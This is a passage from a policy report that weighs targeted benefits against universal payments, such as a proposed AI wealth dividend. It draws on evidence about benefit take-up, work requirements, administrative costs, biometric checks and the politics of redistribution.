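That gap shows that the people who gave up were more likely to qualify than the average applicant. Suppose 100 people used to apply and 50 succeeded, but after the closure 90 apply and 42 succeed. Eight of the ten people who stopped applying would then have qualified, compared with half of all applicants before. This assumes that the closure did not hurt the chances of people who still applied, though it may have, because they also lost help with their paperwork. Longer queues at neighbouring offices seem to have mattered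 more than the extra travel.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because a person can be less needy than other claimants and still be too ill to work. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo compared people who probably all qualified, and found that the hurdles mostly stopped the less needy. Deshpande and Li compared people who would qualify with people who wouldn't, and found that the closures stopped too many of those who would qualify. Those losses were largest among people with little education and moderately severe conditions, so many of the most severely disabled probably still got through.

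In an Indonesian experiment that Vivi Alatas, Rema Hanna, Benjamin Olken and colleagues reported in 2016, some villages automatically enrolled people who passed an asset test, while others made people apply before taking the same test. Recipients were substantially poorer where people had to apply, mainly because better-off people expected to fail the test and didn't bother. Making it slightly harder to apply, for example by moving the application site further away, did not improve the selection further. An application can therefore help a targeted programme because there is a test behind it. An equal dividend has no test to discourage the rich, and if everyone owns a share, anyone who is put off by the application misses out on money the fund owes them.

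### When people wrongly think they don't qualify

British survey data also show that better-off people are less likely to claim benefits they are eligible for. Popova and colleagues divided the people eligible for each benefit into four income groups. In 2023, take-up of Pension Credit was 28 percentage points higher in the poorest group than in the richest. The gap was 24 points for Universal Credit and its predecessors. Lone parents and disabled people were also more likely to claim the working-age benefits. These patterns fit the idea that the claiming process usefully screens out people who need the money less. But the average missed Pension Credit award is £2,600 a year, about two-thirds of what recipients get, so most of the people screened out are hardly comfortable.

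Child Benefit shows more clearly the risk of paying everybody and taxing part of it back. HMRC counts a child as covered even if the parents have opted out of the payments. Mitton, Vella and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Child Benefit take-up in the UK since 2008*, count only families who receive money. On that measure, take-up fell from 96% before the charge on high earners began in 2013 to 91% just afterwards and 81% in 2023.

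Much of that fall came from people sensibly declining money they would have to repay. But take-up also fell among families whose incomes were too low for the charge. In interviews for HMRC, some parents on modest pay assumed they earned too much to claim, and others feared a bill if their income rose later. Mitton and colleagues estimate that families who owed no charge left £1.77 billion unclaimed in 2023. They do not claim to prove that the charge was the cause, and the benefit also lost much of its real value over the same years. One in three new parents now don't claim in their baby's first year, which Ghelani (2026), whose company Policy in Practice analyses benefit take-up, blames on the charge.

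### Arkansas's monthly reports

Eligible people can also lose benefits after they enrol, because some programmes make them prove repeatedly that they still qualify. In June 2018 Arkansas began requiring some adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes, to spend 80 hours a month on work or an equivalent activity such as job training. People aged 30 to 49 had to report their hours online every month unless they were exempt, for example because of pregnancy or disability. Anyone who failed to comply or report for three months in a year lost coverage, as *How Will Medicaid Work Requirements Affect American Healthcare?* explains. A federal judge halted the rule after ten months, but by then nearly 18,000 people had lost Medicaid, according to *Public Views on Medicaid Work Requirements and Mandatory Premiums in Kentucky*.

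Benjamin Sommers and colleagues at Harvard measured the rule's effect in a 2019 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They surveyed about 6,000 low-income adults by phone in late 2016 and late 2018. Among Arkansans aged 30 to 49, the share with Medicaid or subsidised private insurance fell from 70.5% to 63.7%. Because something else might have caused that fall, they compared this group with Arkansans of other ages, whom the rule did not yet cover, and with people in Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas. Relative to those groups, their coverage fell by about 13 percentage points. The margin of error runs from 3 points to 23, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the direction is clear.

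Employment did not rise. According to the survey, more than 95% of the people the rule covered already worked enough or should have been exempt, so it could push hardly anyone into work. About a third had heard nothing about the rule. *The role of nonfinancial factors* cites research that attributes part of the loss of coverage to trouble with the online system, lack of internet access and mistaken beliefs about who qualified. When Sommers and colleagues followed up in 2019, after the judge's ruling, most of the lost coverage had been restored.

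Better design might have prevented some of this, but probably not all. Michigan tried harder to make its rule easy to follow. In *Health Navigator Perspectives on Implementation of Healthy Michigan Plan Work Requirements*, trained helpers praised the state's letters and said the reporting system seemed user-friendly. They still found the rule hard to navigate and expected many people to lose coverage for failing to report, though Michigan stopped the rule before that could happen. In New Hampshire, 17,000 people, about two-thirds of those the rule covered, were on course to lose coverage, but the state did not enforce its penalty.

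Congress has since made a similar rule national. The budget law of July 2025 requires most adults covered by the Affordable Care Act's Medicaid expansion to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. Parents of children aged 13 or under and people with serious health problems are exempt. States have to start by 1 January 2027, although the Health Secretary can give those making a good-faith effort until the end of 2028. The law requires states to check records they already hold, such as payroll data, before they ask anyone for proof, which should avoid some of Arkansas's mistakes. Even so, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the requirement would leave about 5 million more people uninsured by 2034. Only Arkansas and Georgia had enforced such a rule before, so there is little evidence to check that figure against.

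A payment to workers displaced by AI could easily come with the same burdens. If Congress made people show every month that they were looking for work, or that a machine still did their old job, many would lose the payment because they missed a report.

### Who missed the relief payments

In 2020 and 2021 the United States came as close as it ever has to paying everyone. Congress approved three rounds of relief payments of up to $1,200, $600 and $1,400 per adult, with extra for children. The payments shrank for individuals with incomes above $75,000, but most adults qualified for the full amount and didn't have to apply. The IRS took names and bank details from tax returns and used Social Security records to pay pensioners.

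The IRS could not automatically pay people missing from both sets of records. Most had incomes too low to require a tax return and were too young for a pension. The IRS opened a website where they could register, but they had to know about it, trust it and have internet access. In October 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that 9 to 10 million eligible people had still not received all their money.

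The IRS later corrected a different mistake automatically. In December 2024 it announced payments worth $2.4 billion to about a million people who had filed a 2021 return but left the line for the missing relief money blank. It could do this only for people who had filed. Those who had not still had to file a return by April 2025 to claim the money.

Far fewer people went unpaid when South Korea offered relief money to every household in May 2020. About 99% of households had received it within roughly a month. Most had to apply, but they could do so in minutes through their bank card company, and the government already had a register of who lived where. The whole country also heard about the money at once, as it would with the K-Bonus. A short application that everyone knows about can evidently reach almost as many people as automatic payment.

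### Fingerprints at the ration shop

Even a payment with no income test needs a way to stop one person from collecting twice or a middleman from collecting for people who don't exist. India's government sells subsidised grain through ration shops, and dealers have long diverted some of it. The state of Jharkhand introduced machines that checked each customer's fingerprint against Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system.

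Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar worked with the state to introduce the fingerprint machines in a random order across 132 sub-districts, where about 15 million people received rations. This let them compare places that had the machines with places still waiting for them. The machines did not reduce theft on average, but they raised customers' cost of collecting rations, including the value of their time, by 17%. For the 23% of recipients who had not previously linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card, the value of the food they received fell by 10%.

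The state then began using the machines' records to calculate how much grain each dealer should still have, and sent less to dealers whose records showed a surplus. Theft fell, but customers also received less food, because dealers who had already sold the missing grain passed part of the cut on to them.

A check that stops fraud can also stop eligible people from being paid. Suppose a fund sends $200 to each of 10,000 names, and 200 of them are fake, which costs it $40,000. A fingerprint check catches all the fakes but also turns away 300 real people, who are owed $60,000. The fund's accounts would record the full $100,000 as savings, so the check will look like a success unless somebody counts the 300 separately.

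### Paying without an application

To pay people who never apply, a fund needs a register that includes them, and no single list in the United States does. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research group, estimated in 2020 that 12 million people would miss the automatic relief payments. About 9 million of them belonged to households on SNAP or Medicaid, so states already had their names. To pay "everyone in America" from the fund that Senator Sanders proposes, Congress would have to combine these lists with tax, pension and birth records, and would still miss people who appear in none of them. Some immigrants without legal status would have good reason to stay off any federal list.

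Adding a payment to an existing benefit is simpler, but it misses eligible people who never claimed that benefit. The Scottish Government's *Take-up Rates of Scottish Benefits* (2025) describes a supplement that goes automatically to people who already receive a carer's benefit, so a carer who never claimed the main benefit misses both. Popova and colleagues note that Britain did the same with its one-off cost-of-living payments after 2021, so a pensioner who hadn't claimed Pension Credit missed those too.

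The evidence from Jharkhand supports checking people's identity once, when they join the register, rather than at every payment. It also supports a fallback for anyone whose fingerprints fail, such as a code sent by phone or confirmation from a local official. An occasional duplicate is tolerable if the dividend is equal and modest, but would matter more if the payment were large enough to attract organised fraud.

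Eligible people can also go unpaid because the money doesn't reach them. Americans who had given the IRS their bank details often got their first relief payment within weeks, while others waited months for a cheque. If someone has no bank account, the fund can hold the money in their name until they open one, instead of treating it as unclaimed and paying it to someone else.

Each of these tasks is harder across borders. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity and that about 1.3 billion adults have no bank or mobile money account. An international fund could pay people by phone, as Togo did, but it would miss households without a phone. In a district where it paid everyone, it could send staff door to door to list residents, hand out basic phones and record who should receive each family's money. That would be slow, but it would find people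 who are not in any database.

Finally, people whom the fund leaves out need a way to appeal that does not depend on the records that caused the mistake. Citizens of a democracy can write to a member of parliament or go to court, as people in Arkansas did, but someone missed by a foreign fund can do neither. National registers can also exclude people for political reasons. Myanmar, for example, does not recognise most of its Rohingya minority as citizens, so a dividend based on the government's list of citizens would leave them out, and the officials who keep that list should not hear their appeals. The fund would need its own staff or a local partner to hear such cases, with the power to add names and make the missed payments.

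## What it costs to run each kind of programme

Sending staff door to door, keeping a register and hearing appeals all cost money that a fund could otherwise pay out. Supporters of universal payment often argue that targeting spends so much on officials that paying everyone would be cheaper than it looks. The usual measure is the administrative cost ratio, which divides running costs by the money paid out. Some writers divide by the whole budget instead, which gives a smaller number. A programme that spends $50 to pay out $100 has a ratio of 50% by the first method and about 33% by the second.

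### Why the ratio misleads

Checking a family's papers and sending its money takes the same work whatever the size of the payment, so running costs are a smaller share of larger payments. If that work costs $5 a year, it adds 10% to a $50 payment but only 1% to a $500 payment. *The Cost of Poverty Alleviation Transfer Programs* (Caldés, Coady and Maluccio, 2004) describes a programme for poor families in Honduras that paid about a third as much per household as similar ones in Mexico and Nicaragua. The paper estimates that tripling the payments would cut the programme's long-term running costs from $6.80 to about $2.40 per $100 paid out.

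The ratio of running costs to payments also makes young programmes look wasteful. Mexico's PROGRESA began in 1997 to pay poor rural families who sent their children to school and went to health clinics. In its first year it spent $1.34 on running costs for every dollar it paid out, and by 2000 it spent 5 cents. Running costs fell only slightly after 1998, from $48 million to $42 million a year, while payments rose fivefold. The cumulative ratio was 41% at the end of 1998, four times the figure two years later.

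Caldés and colleagues asked staff how they had divided their time, then used the answers to assign salaries and other shared costs to particular activities. The table gives the cost per $100 paid out. The figures for Mexico are adjusted for inflation and wear on equipment.

| Activity | Mexico, 1997 | Mexico, 2000 | Mexico, all four years | Honduras, 1999–2002 | Nicaragua, 2000–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
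| Design and planning | $7.40 | $0.20 | $0.40 | $3.80 | $11.30 |
| Selecting and enrolling families | $81.80 | $0.60 | $4.40 | $11.40 | $13.10 |
| Verifying school and clinic visits | $10.40 | $1.20 | $2.00 | $4.60 | $2.00 |
| Paying families and organising services | $10.60 | $2.10 | $2.40 | $9.70 | $16.40 |
| Monitoring | $12.00 | $0.70 | $1.30 | $3.00 | $6.10 |
| Outside evaluation | $3.70 | $0.30 | $0.50 | $17.50 | $14.00 |
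| **Total** | **$126.00** | **$5.20** | **$11.10** | **$49.90** | **$62.90** |

Mexico's 60 cents for selection in 2000 is too low to use as a forecast, because officials were still relying on surveys from earlier years. They would have had to survey families again as the data went out of date, and doing so every few years could raise the programme's long-run cost from about $4.40 to as much as $8.10 per $100.

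Without the household surveys, PROGRESA would have cost about $7.40 to run per $100 paid out over the four years, instead of $11.10. The surveys were still worth the money, because the poorest 40% of households received 62% of the payments, or $62 from a budget of $111. Without the surveys, the same budget would have paid out about $103, and the poorest 40% would have received $41 of it if every household in the country had got an equal share.

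The programmes in Honduras and Nicaragua look expensive partly because they were small and paid for large outside studies of their effects. They funded clinics and schools as well as families. Honduras's recurring costs were low, but its staff had neglected some of the checks on school and clinic attendance, and early results showed little improvement in children's health. A low cost ratio can therefore reflect poor administration.

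The accounts leave out the time and money that claimants spend. Families in PROGRESA spent more than six hours a month travelling to clinics, waiting, and attending check-ups and health talks. They also paid about 2.5 pesos in fares for every 100 they received, counting only trips they would not otherwise have made. These fares equal more than half of the programme's own long-run cost per 100 pesos, excluding the value of the families' time.

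### Low running costs and large payment errors

A government can also save on administration by checking less, and then pay the wrong people. American official figures for 2024 show how differently the two costs can behave:

| Programme | How it decides who qualifies | Running cost per $100 paid | Overpayments per $100 paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security | Work record, plus age or disability | About $0.50 | Well under $1 |
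| SNAP (food assistance) | Monthly income and household size | About $11, including the states' share | $9.26 |
| Earned Income Tax Credit | Annual tax return | Under $1 | About $27 |

Social Security is cheap to run because its payments are large and officials already hold people's earnings records. Its disability pensions, which need medical evidence, cost several times as much to run per dollar paid out as its retirement pensions. The same agency runs Supplemental Security Income, a means-tested benefit for poor people who are old or disabled, and spends around $7 or $8 on administration for every $100 it pays out. Smaller payments and medical checks account for part of the difference from Social Security, so the means test doesn't account for all of it.

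The tax credit is cheap to run because workers assess themselves on a form that most of them have to file anyway. The US Treasury estimated that about $16 billion of the credit was paid improperly in the 2024 fiscal year. Not all of this was fraud. Many errors concern which adult a child lived with for more than half the year, which separated parents can honestly get wrong. Some of the money may still have reached the poor families it was meant for, since another relative could sometimes have claimed for the same child. The low running cost also excludes the fees that many claimants pay to have their returns prepared.

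Britain has a similar contrast. In 2024–25 the Department for Work and Pensions overpaid about 0.1% of the state pension but 9.7% of Universal Credit, which changes every month with a household's earnings. Across all benefits, the department spends roughly 3p on running costs for each pound of benefit, including the jobcentres that help people look for work.

A government can demand more documents to reduce errors, but this also drives away some eligible people. American states now have a strong reason to demand more. The budget law of July 2025 raises their share of SNAP's administrative costs from half to three-quarters in October 2026. From late 2027, most states with error rates of 6% or more will also pay part of the benefits.

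An equal dividend would avoid errors about income, but not all errors. In the first round of American relief payments in 2020, the government sent nearly $1.4 billion, around 0.5% of the total, to about 1.1 million people who had died. A reasonable guess is that a universal dividend might lose a similar share if its register was good but not perfect.

### Georgia's Pathways to Coverage

Georgia's Pathways to Coverage programme has the worst recent ratio of administrative spending to spending on benefits. It offers Medicaid to poor adults who can prove 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering. From October 2020 to March 2025 the programme spent $54.2 million on administration and $26.1 million on care, according to *Medicaid Demonstrations* (2025), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. That is $2.08 on administration for every dollar of care. The federal government paid 88% of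 the administrative spending. These figures exclude another $20 million in federal grants that Georgia used to advertise the programme.

Some of this spending came from a delay. The Biden administration withdrew its approval in 2021, a court restored it, and enrolment began two years late, in July 2023. State officials told GAO that the pause had raised administrative spending by 20% to 30%. Without the pause, Georgia would still have spent about $1.60 on administration for each dollar of care.

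The larger problem was that few people enrolled. Georgia had expected to cover the equivalent of more than 25,000 people for the whole first year, but over the first 15 months it had fewer than 3,500. Applicants had to prove their hours for the previous month before they could join. The state had paused its penalties for missing later reports, so those can't explain the shortfall. About 15,000 applicants qualified for ordinary Medicaid instead. Georgia officials told ProPublica that they had never designed Pathways to maximise enrolment.

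Administration appears to have fallen to 2% of spending in the six months to March 2025. But Georgia had begun to report the cost of changes to its eligibility system under its general Medicaid budget, and federal officials had approved $6 million for such work that year. Adding half of that would bring administration to about 27 cents per dollar of care, which is about a tenth of the overall figure but still substantial. The federal government has extended the programme through 2026, according to *Georgia's Medicaid-for-work program extended despite higher administrative costs* in Becker's.

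### Does administration take 20 to 30 cents of every dollar?

Some advocates of sharing AI wealth treat costs like Georgia's as normal. Zhao, Whitehead and colleagues (2026) write in *How AI Can Help Boost Wealth and Share It More Fairly* that administration takes "20-30 cents of every program dollar" in many countries, but they give no source for the figure. They add that AI could push this overhead towards zero and that the savings could fund a meaningful share of a basic income.

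The nearest official statement is probably one from the US Treasury, which has contrasted the tax credit, which is cheap to run, with benefits for which the cost of checking eligibility can be up to 20% of spending. Margaret Grosh's 1994 survey of Latin American programmes, which Caldés and colleagues cite, found that administration took from under 1% to 29% of the budget. The median was 9% overall and 10% for programmes with a proxy means test. Her figures are old, and programmes did not all count the same costs, but they put 20 to 30 cents on the dollar at the expensive end, along with new pilots and badly designed schemes. None of the large American and British programmes above comes close to that.

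The savings would also be much smaller than the claim implies. Suppose a programme pays the poorest fifth of a population and spends another 10% of that amount on administration. Paying everyone the same sum would cost five times as much, and eliminating all the administrative costs would cover only 2.5% of the extra money. Even if administration did take 30 cents of each dollar spent, the savings would cover only about 11%.

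If AI makes eligibility checks cheaper, it weakens the cost argument against targeting. The basic income that Zhao and colleagues describe would go to people with low incomes, so it would still require these checks.

### South Korea's consumption coupons

In 2025 South Korea tried to revive spending with two rounds of coupons that could be used only at small local businesses. The first round, from 21 July, gave everyone at least 150,000 won (about $110), with more for poor people and those outside the Seoul region. Critics objected to paying the rich. President Lee Jae-myung replied that "the benefits should at least be enjoyed fairly by the people", according to Asia News Network's *South Korean Cabinet approves universal cash grant amid controversy*. The second round, from 22 September, gave 100,000 won each to everyone except the richest tenth.

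Officials ranked households by their health insurance premiums, then removed those with valuable property or high investment income. According to The Asia Business Daily's *We Even Visited Homes, but 'No Need'... 560,000 People Declined Consumption Coupons*, they expected the asset test alone to exclude 2.48 million people. The number of eligible people fell by 4.9 million, from 50.61 million to 45.67 million, which saved about 494 billion won ($350 million).

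The best evidence on what such a selection costs comes from 2021, when the government planned to pay 250,000 won to the lower 80%. Oh Ju-yeon of the Asia Business Daily obtained the interior ministry's estimates. Paying everyone would have cost 12.93 trillion won and paying the lower 80% 10.34 trillion, a saving of 2.6 trillion. The ministry budgeted 50.9 billion won to run the selective version, including 17.9 billion for the wages of 8,021 temporary staff. The full budget was 0.5% of the payments and 2% of the saving. It is an upper estimate of the cost of selection, because it includes vouchers and publicity that a universal payment would need too. A similar budget in 2025 would have used up about 10% of the saving, because that round excluded fewer people from a smaller payment.

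Selecting recipients also took time. In 2021 the ministry could have started a universal payment in July, as soon as the budget passed, but it expected selection to last until early September. For emergency relief, a six-week delay may matter more than 50.9 billion won.

The 2025 selective round drew 168,000 appeals. A 2026 fuel-price payment limited to the lower 70% drew 134,000 in its first ten days. Officials had processed 106,000 of these and upheld 93,000, or 88%, Herald Business reports. Many people's incomes had fallen since the March premiums that officials used to assess them. Others had recently become eligible for the larger sums that went to the poorest. About 14,000 appeals concerned newborn babies, and a universal payment would also have had to handle these. People who appeal usually have good cases, so 88% is not the error rate of the whole scheme.

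The Asia Business Daily's *97.5% Apply for Second Round of Consumer Coupons... 4.45 Trillion Won Distributed* reports application rates of 98.96% in the universal round and 97.5% in the selective one. The selective round paid less, which gave people less reason to apply, so the drop may have had nothing to do with excluding the rich.

Leaving out the rich did not make the coupons better at raising spending, either. In *민생회복 소비쿠폰의 경제적 효과 평가*, a Bank of Korea study of the coupons' economic effects, Ha, Rhyu and colleagues (2026) asked recipients which purchases they would have made anyway. About 21% of the money from the universal round went on new purchases, compared with 18% from the selective round, which excluded the richest tenth. Poorer people spent a larger share on new purchases in both rounds, so the exclusion should have raised the overall share slightly. The researchers suggest that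 the selective round's smaller payment may have been less noticeable, though their survey can't establish the cause.

### How much a test has to save

Suppose a universal dividend would pay *b* per person and an eligibility test costs *k* per person screened. The test saves money only if it excludes more than a share *k*/*b* of the population. In South Korea's 2021 plan, *k* was about 1,000 won and *b* was 250,000 won, so the test had to exclude only about 0.4% of people to cover its cost, and it excluded 20%.

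For the United States, the table uses the low and high payouts from Senator Sanders's fund, about $100 and $1,030 per resident. The costs of the tests are assumptions. The last of these costs is $300 for a household of two or three people, which is less than SNAP spends on each household it serves.

| Test | Cost per resident | Must exclude, $100 dividend | Must exclude, $1,030 dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
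| Computers match existing tax records | $2 | 2% | 0.2% |
| The same, plus a form that takes an hour, valued at $15 | $17 | 17% | 1.7% |
| Caseworkers check every household | $120 | Impossible | 12% |

Using tax records to exclude the richest tenth would raise everyone else's payment by about $9 with a $100 dividend and $112 with a $1,030 dividend. If each person also had to spend an hour on a form, that time would be worth more than the money saved with the $100 dividend. Caseworkers would cost more than the $100 dividend itself. With the $1,030 dividend, they would cost more than excluding a tenth of people would save, but if the government paid only the poorest fifth, each of them would get about $4,550 even after the caseworkers were paid.

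These thresholds are too low for a test that makes mistakes, because money withheld from people who should have been paid does not count as a saving. If a test excludes 10% of the population but wrongly rejects a fifth of those, only the other 8% count towards covering its cost. Appeals add to that cost. A government that can recover the dividend through tax also has less to gain from a separate test.

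A small fund therefore has the strongest reason to concentrate its money but can least afford to identify the right people. It can avoid that expense by using existing information, such as tax records, birth records or a map of poor districts. An international fund would have to pay for its own surveys in many places, but these would cost little compared with the sums it might give. At $4 a household, a fund that surveyed five households for each one it chose would spend $20 per recipient household. If it then paid a family of five $500 to $1,000 a year, as Brookings' proposed trial implies, the surveys would cost 2% to 4% of the first year's payments.

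## Whether voters keep a programme alive

Comparisons of cost and accuracy usually assume a fixed budget, but politicians set budgets and can cut them. In the invented village, universal payment would give the poorest 20 households more than the test did only if its budget were more than three times as large. Many supporters of universal payment believe that broad programmes do win larger budgets, and that programmes for the poor shrink into the "poor benefits" Sen described.

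### The paradox of redistribution

The best-known version of this argument comes from two Swedish scholars, Korpi and Palme (1998). In *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality*, they compared Australia, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. They concluded that the more a country aims its benefits at the poor, "the less likely we are to reduce poverty and inequality". Their reasoning has five steps:

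1. Where benefits go only to the poor, middle-income voters pay for a system that gives them little, so they side with the rich to hold spending down.
2. Where benefits go to nearly everyone, middle-income voters side with low earners to defend them.
3. Governments need middle-income votes, so broad systems end up with larger budgets.
4. Good public benefits give people less reason to buy private pensions and insurance, which do little to reduce inequality.
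5. The larger budget more than makes up for the smaller share of each dollar that goes to the poor.

Korpi and Palme used household surveys from around 1985. They measured targeting by how heavily benefits were concentrated among people with low incomes, and inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. If taxes and benefits lower a country's Gini from 0.40 to 0.28, they have cut inequality by 30%.

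Countries with larger budgets removed much more inequality, and countries that targeted more removed less, though the second correlation was weaker. Korpi and Palme had no data on alliances between classes or on whether such alliances produced the larger budgets, so the political part of their argument rested on theory.

The paradox of redistribution also supports an AI dividend less than its reputation suggests, because Korpi and Palme warned against equal payments as well as targeted ones. They thought benefits linked to past earnings redistributed more in the end. An engineer who expects the same small pension as a cleaner will probably buy a private one, and then has little reason to defend the public one. An equal dividend of $1,000 a year would have the same problem.

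### A three-person vote

Economists later turned the political argument into formal models. *More for the Poor Is Less for the Poor* (Gelbach and Pritchett 1997, journal version 2002) describes a policymaker who decides how to divide the money and voters who then choose the tax rate.

The argument uses three voters, each representing a third of a large population. The poor voter earns nothing. The middle voter earns $40,000 but has a 10% chance of losing her job and earning nothing. The rich voter earns $60,000 and faces no such risk. For every three people, average taxable income totals 0.9 × $40,000 + $60,000, or $96,000, and an average of 1.1 people have no income.

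The poor voter wants the highest possible tax and the rich voter wants none, so the middle voter decides. In the logarithmic model, she chooses the tax rate *t* that maximises

0.9 × ln(income in work) + 0.1 × ln(income out of work).

If the money goes only to people with no income, a worker who earns $40,000 and is taxed at rate *t* keeps $40,000 × (1 − *t*) in work and would get $96,000 × *t*/1.1 out of work. If everyone gets the money, each payment is $32,000 × *t*, so she has $40,000 − $8,000 × *t* in work and would have $32,000 × *t* out of work.

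| | Only people with no income are eligible | Everyone is eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rate the middle voter chooses | 10% | 50% |
| Money raised from every three people | $9,600 | $48,000 |
| Payment, and the poor voter's whole income | $8,700 | $16,000 |
| Middle voter's income in work | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| Rich voter's income | $54,000 | $46,000 |

A policymaker who treated the 10% tax as fixed would choose targeting, because $9,600 provides $8,700 for each person with no income but only $3,200 each if everyone gets a share. But after the vote, the poor voter does better under universal payment.

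For the middle voter, the programme is insurance against losing her job, and universal payment makes that insurance cheaper. Each extra percentage point of tax costs her $400 while she works. Under universal payment, she gets $320 of that back, so she gives up $80 to add $320 to her income if she loses her job, or 25 cents per dollar of protection. Under targeting, she gives up the full $400 to add about $870, or 46 cents per dollar.

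Gelbach and Pritchett prove the general result for any voters who dislike risk, including those who care somewhat about the poor. In their model, more targeting always leaves the poor and middle voters worse off and gives the rich voter more money.

But nobody in the model works less when taxes rise, and a 50% tax would surely reduce work somewhat. Suppose taxes above 20% raised no more money. The middle voter would then choose 20% under universal payment, and the poor voter would get $6,400, less than under targeting. Universal payment is better for the poor voter only if revenue keeps growing until the tax passes about 27%. The model in *Inequality, Social Insurance, and Redistribution* (Moene and Wallerstein, 2001) includes this loss from taxation. In it, sharing benefits with people in work always increases the budget that voters support, but the poor may gain or lose.

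A companion paper, *Political Support for Targeted versus Universalistic Welfare Policies*, describes how a targeted benefit could disappear. As it shrinks, fewer people in the majority expect ever to receive it, so they vote to cut it again, possibly to zero. Self-interested voters, however, always keep some universal benefit. The difference between targeted and universal benefits is smaller if voters are partly altruistic.

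All these models depend on voters being able to enlarge the budget. If an AI fund pays out 5% of its value each year, share prices largely determine the budget, and paying everyone will not triple it. Universal payments could still give more voters a reason to stop politicians from raiding the fund, or to demand a larger stake in AI companies.

### Later tests of the paradox

The correlation between universal benefits and redistribution weakened as researchers added countries and years. *Two decades after Korpi and Palme’s “paradox of redistribution”* (Gugushvili and Laenen, 2021) reviews this work. Lane Kenworthy found that the correlation was strong in 1985, weaker by 1995 and gone by 2005. Denmark had become more selective and still redistributed a great deal. American pensions had matured, which made the US system look more universal, but it did not redistribute much more.

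Marx, Salanauskaite and Verbist (2013), in *The paradox of redistribution revisited*, tried several ways of measuring income and redistribution in 25 rich countries. They found either no relationship between targeting and redistribution or a weak one, with more targeted systems redistributing slightly more rather than less. Every country that redistributed heavily also had some strongly targeted programmes. Perhaps broad pensions and health care make middle-income voters more willing to accept extra help for the poor, as Skocpol's "targeting within universalism" suggests.

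Part of the disagreement is about what "universal" means. Brady and Bostic (2014), in *Paradoxes of social policy*, treat universality and targeting as separate characteristics, since a country can pay every family a child benefit and give poor families more. In their samples of 20 rich democracies and 37 countries, both characteristics were associated with larger transfers and less poverty. Neither association with poverty remained once they accounted for the size of transfers and the other characteristic. Public support for redistribution was lower where targeting was stronger, but it had no clear relationship with the size of transfers.

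Olivier Jacques and Alain Noël defended the paradox of redistribution in 2018. They measured how universal a system was by the share of benefits that were means-tested and the share of social spending that was private, instead of by who received the money. In 20 rich countries, more universal systems spent more, and the higher spending explained their lower poverty. Wim Van Lancker and Natascha Van Mechelen found the opposite for child benefits in 26 European countries, where more targeted systems reduced child poverty more and did not have smaller budgets. The countries that did best paid all families and gave poor ones extra.

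*In Search of a Paradox of Redistribution* (Coady, 2023) studied 28 rich countries and separated pensions and other social insurance from social assistance, such as family benefits and help for the poor. It measures the gain from redistribution as *λ* × *τ*, where *τ* is the budget as a share of household income and *λ* is the average value of a dollar paid out. A dollar paid to someone with the average income counts as 1 and, in the paper's main version, a dollar paid to someone with half that income counts as 2. A country that spends 10% of household income with a *λ* of 2 gains 0.20, while one that spends 25% with a *λ* of 1.1 gains 0.275. The paradox holds if a higher *λ* comes with a budget so much smaller that the product falls.

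Coady found this pattern clearly in social insurance, which is mostly pensions, but found little sign of it in social assistance. When he counted only the money that reached the poorest fifth of people, targeted systems did about as well as universal ones. Most of the evidence for the paradox comes from pensions, and an AI dividend unconnected to past earnings would differ greatly from them.

### Why comparing countries cannot show the cause

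Even a strong correlation would not show that universal benefits had caused the larger budgets. Marx and colleagues point out that strong solidarity among a country's people may lead it to choose generous benefits, high minimum wages and strong unions. Another country would not gain that solidarity by adopting the same benefit rules.

A government short of money may also target benefits to save some, so a shrinking budget can be the cause of targeting rather than its result. Coady gives Finland as a possible case of the paradox. After 1990 it spent less on social assistance and means-tested more of what remained. On his measure, the gain from this spending fell from 17.5% in 1995 to 11% in 2010. But Finland went through a severe depression in the early 1990s, which could explain both the cuts and the targeting.

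Measures of targeting can also mislead. If two countries pay the same benefit for every child, but most children in one of them live in poor families, a measure based on who receives the money will show that country as more targeted, although the rules are identical. The small sample is also a problem. Korpi and Palme's correlation covered only 11 countries, and Gugushvili and Laenen argue that including Mediterranean countries, which targeted little and redistributed little, would have made it much weaker.

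*The Paradox of Redistribution in Time* (Garcia-Fuente, 2021) follows 53 countries from 1967 to 2018. Many rich countries started with small, targeted systems and redistributed more as they widened them, which fits the paradox. But those countries were also getting richer and older, and an ageing population raises pension spending whatever voters think of targeting.

The weakest part of the theory is the alliance between classes. Surveys show that middle-income people disagree with richer and poorer people about welfare about as much in universal systems as in targeted ones. Support for redistribution tends to be higher in universal systems, but this may be because more people receive benefits or because the rules seem fairer.

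Broad programmes do not reliably escape cuts either. Kenneth Nelson compared 18 rich countries between 1990 and 2002 and found that pensions, sick pay and unemployment insurance held their value slightly better than means-tested benefits. But in nearly half the countries, means-tested benefits did better than at least one of the three.

### American programmes since 1979

The history of single programmes gives a clearer view of how voters and politicians behave. Robert Greenstein spent decades defending programmes for the poor as head of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Greenstein (2022), in *Targeting vs. Universalism, and Other Factors That Affect Social Programs’ Political Strength*, reports that federal spending per American on targeted programmes rose by 280% after inflation between 1979 and 2019. Spending on the three main universal programmes (Social Security, Medicare and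 unemployment insurance) rose by 154%. The individual programmes vary much more than the two averages:

| Programme | Income limit | What people get | Who funds the benefits | What happened, 1979–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash welfare | Yes | Cash, mostly for parents without jobs | Federal and state governments | Families paid per 100 poor families with children fell from 82 to 23 |
| Medicaid and children's health insurance | Yes | Health care | Federal and state governments | Spending per American rose sevenfold |
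| SNAP | Yes | Help with buying food | Federal government | Spending per American nearly doubled |
| Earned Income Tax Credit | Yes | A tax refund for low-paid workers | Federal government | Claimants rose from 7.1 million to 26.7 million |
| Unemployment insurance | No | Cash for people who lose jobs | Mainly state taxes on employers | Share of unemployed people paid fell from 41% to 28% |
| Social Security | No | Pensions based on past earnings | Federal payroll tax | Spending grew as the population aged, but Congress raised the full pension age from 65 to 67 |

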